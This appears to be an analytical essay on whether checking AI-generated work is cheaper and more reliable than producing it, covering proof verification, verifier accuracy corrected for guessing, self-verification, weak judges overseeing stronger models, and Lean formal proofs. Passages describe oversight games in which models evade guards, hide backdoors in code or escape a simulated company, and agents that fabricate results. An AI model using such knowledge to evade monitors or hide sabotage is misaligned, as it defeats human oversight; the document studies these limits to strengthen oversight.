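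These accounts record dates but not hours, so dates are the only evidence they give of how long people need to digest the proofs. Readers found some errors within days. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. A reader can stop at the first fatal error, but must read the whole proof to find that there is none.

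Experts could also recognise ideas quickly. Within days, the mathematician Roman Sauer reported in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that two of the solutions used a technique from his own work. Before the month was over, Xie (2026) had extracted the main ideas from 38 of the 372 families, about a tenth, in *What the Machine Invented*, leaving the validity of the arguments for later study.

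Understanding a whole proof took much longer. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note that mathematicians were still digesting OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, when the 722 manuscripts arrived a month later. They use "verification debt" to mean the checks not yet done on a result that people have begun to build on. The new manuscripts already depend on one another in this way. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper which proves that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to check those too.

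The Komlós conjecture shows what digesting a proof can involve. It states that for any number of vectors of length at most 1, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that every coordinate of the sum stays below a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof, by an AI research agent called Odin, was technical and used heavy machinery. The mathematician Afonso Bandeira then found that much of the machinery was unnecessary if one does not need the best constant, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof. The experts partly redid the work, and later readers have an easier argument to check.

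Suppose an expert needs a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, to check one of the 372 results. Checking all of them would take about 60,000 hours, or 30 people working for a year, compared with roughly 1,100 hours of model time to produce them. The month is a guess, and few people have the expertise to check any one result. To test the cost version, though, we would have to compare that month with the time the same expert would need to find the proof. Moshkovitz had tried for years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, so even a year spent reading a proof would take her less time than finding one.

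That comparison is becoming less relevant as more mathematicians get access to such models. Like the programmer who asks for a draft, a mathematician can request a proof in a few minutes, but establishing that it is right may take her weeks. Screening, such as spotting a sign error, recognising a familiar technique or setting aside a weak paper, still takes little effort in mathematics, as in the rest of science. A supervisor who has to be sure that a result is true will often need to do far more work than that.

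## Are checks more accurate than attempts?

Referees and conference committees leave few records of how often they were right. Language models are easier to test, because researchers can have one model answer thousands of questions with known answers and then judge answers to the same questions. These tests bear directly on the reliability version of the claim, that an agent's verdicts are right more often than its attempts. Raw scores are usually much higher for verdicts than for attempts, but guessing can account for most of the gap.

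### Allowing for guesses

Suppose a model can recall 45 facts out of 100 and has no information about the other 55. If a researcher asks it to state each fact, such as the final score of a basketball game, it gets 45 right, since a guess almost never hits the exact score. If she instead asks whether a stated score is correct, and half of her statements are false, it gets the same 45 right and about half of the other 55 by luck. Its accuracy rises to about 72.5 percent, although it knows no more than before.

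Davidson and colleagues define two scores that allow for this. U_G is the share of open questions that the model answers correctly, and U_V is the share of its verdicts that are right. If α is the share of false statements among those the model has to judge, then

U_V = (1 − α) · (true positive rate) + α · (true negative rate).

A model that always gave the likelier verdict would score max(α, 1 − α) without knowing anything, so they subtract that amount:

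U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α).

If only one statement in ten is false, a verifier has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to score above zero. If half are false, U_V is the balanced accuracy and the deduction is one half, so a perfect verifier scores 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect generator. Doubling U_V′ puts both scores on the same scale. For the model in the example, this gives 45 percent, the share of facts it can recall.

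The correction matters a great deal for commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked Google's and OpenAI's early-2026 models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. They also had each model judge both the true value of each fact and an altered value. The gaps they report for these models do not include the deduction for guessing. The last column of the table applies it, with the doubling.

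| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The raw gaps run from 18 to 39 points. After the deduction, five of the six models are within four points as accurate at judging as at answering. GPT 5.4 nano, which declined many of the open questions, gave verdicts that were less accurate than a coin flip.

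### Facts a model has half learned

For some facts, the gap between checking and answering is larger than these averages show. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80 percent of true scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones, which comes to 68 percent after the deduction. Suppose two friends disagree about the score of such a game and one of them is right. If the model judges each claim separately, it accepts only the right one in 70 percent of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4 percent. Since the overall averages are nearly equal, the model's verdicts must be less accurate than its answers on some other facts.

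Davidson and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much people have written about each fact. When a fact has very little coverage, a model can neither recognise nor produce it. With more coverage the model can recognise the fact but not produce it, and with plenty it can do both.

They tested this explanation with made-up facts that no model could have seen before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They invented 25 facts in each of six categories, including politics, medicine and religion, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact. Then they trained two sizes of open model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), using only these sentences and none of the test questions. To cancel out any tendency to agree, they asked for each verdict twice, once as "is this correct?" and once as "is this incorrect?".

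In every model family, the models could judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, their verdicts were well above chance while almost every open answer was wrong, a gap that correcting for guessing would not remove. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, accuracy on open answers collapsed. Verdict accuracy fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

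Recognition was less useful after a fact changed. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each had a new answer, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the new and old answers when judging. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with the Billboard song chart. They rejected a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later less often than they rejected a random song from the top ten. A verifier that learned from old sources may therefore approve outdated claims.

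Raising GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help much either. The model accepted 91 percent of true statements, up from 71, but rejected only 43 percent of false ones, down from 54.

All of this concerns factual gaps, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it, as it is for people. In a computational gap, checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes a small language model trained to tell routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start from other orderings of the points. On new networks, the model ranked the genuine route above the false one 99.3 percent of the time, but it never produced a correct route itself. Aesthetic gaps, such as between recognising good prose and writing it, are harder to measure because there is no agreed right answer.

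### When most attempts are wrong

A verifier can be much more accurate than the generator it checks and still accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose a generator is right 10 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct answers and rejects 80 percent of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 80 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the generator's answers, but only 80 of the 260 answers it accepts, or 31 percent, are correct.

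By the formula of Davidson and colleagues, with α at 0.9, this verifier scores below zero, because rejecting everything would be right 90 percent of the time. Yet it triples the share of correct answers. The user needs to know something else, namely how many accepted answers are correct:

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of attempts that are right, t is the true positive rate and f is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. With the same verifier, the result is 80 percent if the generator is right half the time and 4 percent if it is right one time in 100. To make 95 percent of accepted answers correct in the original example, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one incorrect answer in 200. It now accepts one in five.

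If an answer had to pass three checks of this quality, and their errors were independent, 88 percent of the accepted answers would be correct. But AI verifiers tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. When Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 judged false statements about the S&P 500, they both accepted the same one 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

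Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report a real case with a similar result. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5 percent) correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 were valid answers to a misread or badly stated problem, which no check of the reasoning would have caught. Nobody graded the answers that the verifier rejected, so its error rates are unknown.

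AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so more of their answers to the same list would be correct. But a stronger system also moves on to harder problems, where correct answers are rare again. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that keeps generating results and stores whatever its verifier accepts. Let M be the chance that a candidate is both correct and new, and U the chance that it is wrong. The share of errors among the newly stored results is then about

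f·U / (t·M + f·U).

Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct candidates (t) and 1 percent of wrong ones (f), and nine candidates in ten are wrong. If every correct candidate is new, errors make up 10 percent of what the system stores. Later, when most correct candidates repeat known results and only one candidate in 100 is both correct and new, errors make up 53 percent. At one in 1,000 they make up 92 percent, even though t and f have not changed. To keep the share of errors constant at the same t, the verifier would have to accept wrong candidates a tenth as often each time new results became ten times rarer. If the system also trains on what it has stored, its errors can become more likely to recur.

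### Choosing the best of many attempts

Developers often have a model attempt a problem many times and use a verifier to pick an answer, because the correct answer may appear without being the most common. This happened with Llama on the hard science questions, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same on many mathematics problems, with 10,000 samples each.

The verifier's mistakes limit how much extra attempts can help. If the generator that is right 10 percent of the time keeps trying until the verifier with 80 percent accuracy accepts an answer, it takes about four tries on average, and the accepted answer is correct 31 percent of the time. Allowing more tries would not raise that figure, because the search stops at the first acceptance.

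*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short programming tasks. It used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were really correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to fail the hidden ones if they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited tries, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

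Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program. The best number of tries was often below ten, even if the tries cost nothing. Tasks that take many tries tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number of tries was zero.

A verifier can also score all the answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proves that when the answers' true quality and the verifier's scores both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in quality is the correlation between them times what a perfect verifier would gain from the same number of answers. This is because the part of the quality that the scores don't track averages out to zero, whichever answer the verifier picks. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing among 1,000 answers gains about as much as a perfect verifier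 gains from 12.

In practice, more answers can do harm, although under this rule they always help a little. In the same paper, a verifier judged small computer programs by which operations they contained, without running them. The true quality of the programs it picked rose until it had about 512 to choose from, then fell. With 2,048, its picks matched only 10 percent of the test cases, compared with 83 percent for a verifier that ran the programs. The more candidates there are, the more likely one of them has the features the verifier overrates. In a larger version of the experiment, the quality levelled off instead of falling.

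The paper found a similar loss when a weak language model judged real code, and a smaller one with a stronger judge. An AI adversary that tried to write persuasive solutions failed to raise the judge's scores. But choosing the honestly written solutions that the judge scored highest produced large overestimates, so selection can defeat a verifier even when nothing tries to deceive it.

### Models that judge their own work

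In the base-rate example, the verifier is at least more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether a model does that with its own answers. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, each with one version that required writing an answer and another that required choosing one. On ten of the tasks, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing them.

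That finding compares models with people, not a model's verdicts with its own attempts, so it does not contradict the reliability version of the claim. The paper's more relevant result concerns subtle mistakes, which are the kind a model usually makes. When GPT-4 chose a summary of an article, it was always right if the wrong summaries were off topic. If they were subtly wrong, it was right 19 percent of the time, while people's accuracy stayed high.

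Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. A model can lose accuracy by revising its answers even if it recognises many of its errors. Suppose it answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, then fixes 6 of its 20 wrong answers and makes 8 of its 80 right ones wrong. It ends with 78 correct, although it was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

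Later work suggests that the problem was partly that models did not start checking. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own output or in a message from someone else. Models often corrected the other person's error and continued past their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the benchmark's measure of this blind spot was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models were able to find the errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also planted errors in models' reasoning and found that open models often corrected them before finishing the answer.

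Models also differ in how well they judge their own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check proofs for hard mathematical problems step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93 percent of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85 percent of those in GPT-5's proofs, but it was worst at finding errors in its own proofs. GPT-5 judged its own proofs more reliably.

The worst results come from tasks where checking means doing the same work again. To check a statement about a medical scan, a model usually has to read the scan again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers without being told which model had written them. On average the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers, and almost half of all their verdicts were wrong. Each model's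 odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not fix this, because the new answer repeated or agreed with the original error in 79 percent of cases. Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and the models corrected fewer than 6 percent of them.

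Jin and colleagues had more success by turning the check into a narrower question. The model answers the original question again, and if the new answer differs, it identifies one visible feature that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh copy of the model looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and its observation decides the verdict. In a first trial, this approach withdrew 24 percent of the wrong acceptances, but also 12 percent of the right ones. The full method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative's.

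Having a model check its own answer may also add little to the information available from writing it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared models' verdicts on their own answers with the probabilities they gave those answers while writing them. For some models, the verdicts were clearly better than the average probability per word, but much of that advantage disappeared when they were compared with the answer's total probability. The results also varied with the model and sometimes with the wording of the request.

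Training a model to judge its own work can improve its verdicts and may also improve its attempts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The models then solved problems on six benchmarks about as well as models trained to produce solutions, and with much shorter reasoning. A gap between a model's verdicts and its attempts may therefore shrink once developers train on it.

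## Can a weaker judge check a stronger agent's work?

The capability version of the claim is about a judge who knows less than whoever wrote the answer, such as a person supervising an AI system that is better than they are at the work. A model that judges its own answers, by contrast, knows as much as the writer. The evidence in this section comes from judges who see the task and the answer, without another AI system criticising the answer or arguing against it, as in a debate.

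### Fifteen models judging one another

*Variation in Verification* compared how well each of 15 language models solves problems with how well it judges solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and the other was GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of about 4,400 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged a sample of all the models' solutions without seeing the right answers. Where possible, half of the sampled solutions were correct.

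The verifiers accepted most correct solutions, with true positive rates mostly above 70 percent and approaching 100 percent for the strongest generators. But their true negative rates fell steeply as the generators got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer model that solves more hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B does. Even if it accepted every correct solution by the stronger model, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5 percent. If 90 percent of the stronger model's solutions were correct, about 92 percent of the solutions accepted by such a verifier would be correct.

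The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so harder questions do not explain the fall. Weak generators' wrong solutions often contradict themselves, contain arithmetic errors or stop before giving an answer. Strong generators more often overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution reads well. The pattern also held for verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict.

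As problems get harder, verifiers mainly get worse at recognising correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers in training, reports that the study's verifiers rejected 0.6 percent of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter. One reason is that a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers.

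In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up the same is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the right colour. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct solution. On hard problems, 39 percent of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of its own.

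Accepting only answers that match its own can make a verifier worse than a coin flip. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and, if wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, accepts half of them. Its balanced accuracy is 25 percent. On the hardest verbal reasoning questions, the verifiers in the study scored below 50 percent.

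Better solvers were generally better judges, but how closely the two skills were related depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judging skill rose almost linearly with solving skill. On easy ones, two models that solved nearly everything could still differ by about 10 points in judging. On hard ones, better solvers were barely better judges. Among mathematics problems that the average model solved 20 to 30 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40 percent and Qwen3-32B about 60 percent, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent. Subtracting 50 percent for guessing and doubling the result, as in the previous section, gives 40 percent, which is about what we would expect if the models could judge only the problems they could solve.

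In one of the paper's results, the judge is stronger than the agent, so the result doesn't show that a weaker judge can check a stronger agent. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o gave the right answer 95.2 percent of the time and wrote 483 tokens (words or parts of words) per prompt. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions and GPT-4o only judged them, 95.4 percent of the accepted solutions were right, and GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per prompt. This supports the cost version of the premise, since GPT-4o wrote 60 percent fewer tokens when judging than when solving. The support is limited, because Qwen3-4B was right 93.8 percent of the time without any checking, so GPT-4o's verdicts removed only about a quarter of the errors.

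### The same effect in tests and reward models

Fixed tests also miss more of a stronger model's errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used a larger set of tests to identify incorrect short programs and measured how many of them passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. The ordinary tests passed 1.5 percent of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o.

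The stronger model can still be safer to use, even if the tests catch a smaller share of its wrong programs. Suppose the tests pass every correct program, and that the small model is right one time in ten and GPT-4o nine times in ten. About 12 percent of the programs accepted from the small model would then be wrong, compared with 3 percent of those accepted from GPT-4o. This is why Stroebl and colleagues could find that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. But if an AI system may be sabotaging its work, the share of wrong programs that the tests catch matters more, because a single one that gets through may be enough to cause harm.

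For reward models, which give a score instead of a pass or fail, the effect depends on where the overseer sets the passing score. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama 3.1 model. When both Llama models had the same passing score, the larger one's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is no more than chance.

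The reward models had been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right or wrong. An overseer can correct for this, but needs a sample of the stronger system's answers that someone has already graded correctly. When the work is beyond the overseers' ability, there may be nobody who can grade it.

### Combining many weak judges

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine up to 33 reward models and AI judges, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their method, Weaver, turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the least useful verifiers and gives the others weights according to their accuracy. The difficulty is estimating that accuracy without an answer key. As in the previous section, p is the share of answers that are correct, and t and f are the shares of correct and incorrect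 answers that a verifier accepts. If the errors of verifiers i and j are independent, the share of answers that both accept is

p·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

Weaver counts, for each pair of verifiers, how often both accept an answer, which requires no labels. It estimates p from a small labelled sample, about 1 percent of the data, and then finds the values of t and f that best fit the counts.

The weights follow from these values. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. A good verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 9 when it accepts. A poor one that accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones multiplies them by only 1.2, so about twelve such verifiers must all accept an answer to raise the odds as much as the good one does.

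When Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question and Weaver picked one, the picks were right 87.7 percent of the time on average across several benchmarks. That is about as accurate as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that had been trained much further. Weaver's verifiers were at most slightly larger than the generator, but many had been trained specifically to score answers.

Iyengar found that the gain depends on the subject. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for answers picked by ordinary AI judges. On hard science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single call to one judge.

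The independence assumption also fails badly in some cases. Eight AI judges accepted, on average, about half of the wrong mathematics answers. If their errors were independent, about 15 percent of the wrong answers would be accepted by at least six of the eight judges, but the actual share was a third. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one therefore hardly changed the results in mathematics, although it did help on the science questions.

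### Judges from another family

If models make the same mistakes, a judge from a different developer may be more useful than a more capable one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy rises if a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Verifiers from another family, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen model, helped most, and models checking their own answers helped least. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

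Newer models may gain little from checking their own work afterward because they already check it while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer, rather than asking the second model for a verdict. On exam-style multiple-choice questions, this signal ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 73 percent of the time on average, compared with about 59 percent for the first model's own uncertainty and 50 percent for guessing. How much better the second model was at the questions made no detectable difference, and some of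 the best results came from pairs of the same size from different families. On trivia questions, however, a more capable second model helped, presumably because it had learned facts that the first had not.

These results are stronger evidence that an equally capable judge can check an agent's work than that a weaker one can. In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. In one pair whose accuracy differed by only one point, the signal was worse than guessing on trivia questions. On school mathematics problems, having the second model solve the problem and comparing answers worked much better than using the signal, but a judge that cannot solve the problem cannot do this. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) used a similar signal to train models, and the gains were generally larger when the second model was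 more capable.

The advantage of an outside judge may also shrink over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

### Smaller questions for a small judge

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks a verdict into simple factual questions that a small model can answer and leaves the reasoning to a solver, a program that checks logical rules exactly. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The small model only has to extract whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in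 date. The solver finds that the total is within budget but the hotel starts a day too early, and rejects the booking.

The clearest gains came on a benchmark of agents that may invent results instead of admitting failure. The judges and agents were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges were right 78 to 85 percent of the time about the smallest agents and 62 to 71 percent about the largest. With the new method, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 percent for agents of every size, and the smallest judge was right about the largest agent more than 90 percent of the time. The method uses the record of what the agent did and ignores the agent's explanations, so persuasive explanations have little effect.

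On two other benchmarks, which cover unsafe actions and users' constraints, the method was right only 64 to 84 percent of the time, even with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Most of the remaining errors came from turning the user's request into rules and from extracting the facts. Also, "right" in these tests means agreeing with a panel of three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so any blind spot the panel shares would not show up in the scores.

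### Success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of the capability gap. They had models play games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini, usually a more capable model, from evading oversight. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as chess federations do for players. If the ratings are G for the Guard and H for the Houdini, the Guard wins with probability

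1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it 9 percent.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the player can do no better. The slopes of the lines indicate which side benefits when models improve.

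| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program hides unwanted behaviour | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
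| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step must succeed. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If the Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher, a single check succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each with probability 76 percent and both with probability 58 percent. With three equal steps, the probability of winning all of them is 56 percent. If the game favours neither side, a single check across the same 400-point gap succeeds 9 percent of the time, and two steps succeed 6 percent of the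 time. Splitting oversight into steps helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage.

The figure for debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Of the four games, Backdoor Code is closest to a judge assessing finished work without help. The Houdini adds hidden behaviour to a correct program, and the Guard reads the result with the comments removed.

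Stronger Houdinis won this game more often because their backdoors were more likely to work, not because working backdoors were harder to spot. Even the strongest won at most about half their games against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10 percent seems to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the tested models. The backdoors were also simple and often would have been obvious to people. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the games show that the overseer's chances depend on both the kind of task and the capability gap.

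### Frontier models and human judges

Most of the generators in these studies are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues provide some newer evidence by also having Claude Opus 4.5 judge agents without the solver. Their conclusion that ordinary judges get worse as agents become more capable fits the results on the deception benchmark, where the judge was right 61 to 64 percent of the time about agents built on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 63 to 71 percent for the Qwen agents. But on the other two benchmarks, the judge was more accurate on average about the commercial models' agents. The judge was also at least as capable as the agents, so these results do not test a weaker judge.

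There is less evidence about people. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The business consultants who did worse with GPT-4 than without it could do the task themselves, so people can fail to catch errors even without a capability gap.

Splitting a task into parts may help a human judge, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will be matters of judgement too. For example, someone may have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a newer model is secretly working against its developers, and experts disagree about such questions. Splitting the task helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in AI safety research.

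### What "weaker" has to mean

A judge may lack only time or information. The engineer who reviews the payments change could perhaps have written it herself, given a week to learn about database locks. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models, several of them frontier models, monitored poorly, and their performance had no detectable relation to their capability. They became nearly perfect once the researchers told them what to compare. Judges like these need a better specification or more time, and the remaining question is whether checking the work takes less time and effort than doing it.

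A judge may instead be weaker in general but good at a particular check. A small model can read a check-in date about as well as a large one, so the capability version can hold for that check. But someone first has to turn the task into questions like this, and the evidence needed to answer them has to be on record. This can be done for a travel booking, but nobody has shown how to do it for a new scientific theory or a plan for training a safe AI system.

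The hardest case is a judge who is worse than the agent at the task, as people will be if they supervise systems that do better research than they can. When the 15 models judged one another's work on hard problems without aid, they did somewhat better than guessing in mathematics but worse than guessing in verbal reasoning, and they caught fewer errors when the author was stronger. Verdicts only somewhat better than guessing may be good enough to sort drafts before a more careful check, but not to approve control software for a dam. The results could differ for work that the judge can try out.

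## Proofs checked by machine

The weak judges in the last section struggled because they had to follow the generator's reasoning to tell whether it was sound. A formal proof removes that need, because it sets out every step in a language so exact that a simple program can check it. The judge needs to understand only what the proof establishes. All three versions of the premise come closer to being true at once for formal proofs than anywhere else, provided that somebody can tell whether the proved statement is the one people meant.

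The idea goes back about a century to the mathematician David Hilbert, as Nesterov explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from A and "A implies B". Mathematicians do not write papers this way, because the lists would be far too long. Anyone who wants such a proof uses a program called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

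### What Lean does

A Lean user states a theorem and supplies a proof. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem swap_example (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces propositions A and B, and assumes h, a proof of "A and B". It ends with the conclusion, "B and A". The second line is the proof term. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B, so the term proves "B and A" by swapping the two halves of h.

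A small program called the kernel decides whether to accept the term. The conclusion requires a pair whose first member proves B and whose second member proves A. The right half of h proves B and the left half proves A, so the kernel accepts the term. If the author had kept the halves in their original order, the first member would have proved A instead of B, and the kernel would have rejected the term. The proof of a famous theorem is a much larger term, but the kernel applies the same rules to it.

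Most users give Lean higher-level instructions, called tactics, and Lean builds the term from them. For this theorem the single word "grind" is enough. Lecture notes from MIT describe both tactics and AI-written code as "untrusted search", because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The term is a certificate, like the list of true and false values that solves a 3-SAT problem.

New proofs can also cite old ones. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

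### What has to be right

Anyone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it relies on more than the kernel.

| What has to be right | How it can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A missing check lets a false proof through | Checking the proof again with other kernels |
| The axioms | The author assumes something that gives the result away | Lean can list the axioms behind each theorem |
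| The compiler, the supporting software and the hardware | A correct kernel gives a wrong answer when it runs | Running kernels built in different ways on different machines |
| The statement and its definitions | The theorem is true but is not the intended one | People who read the statement |

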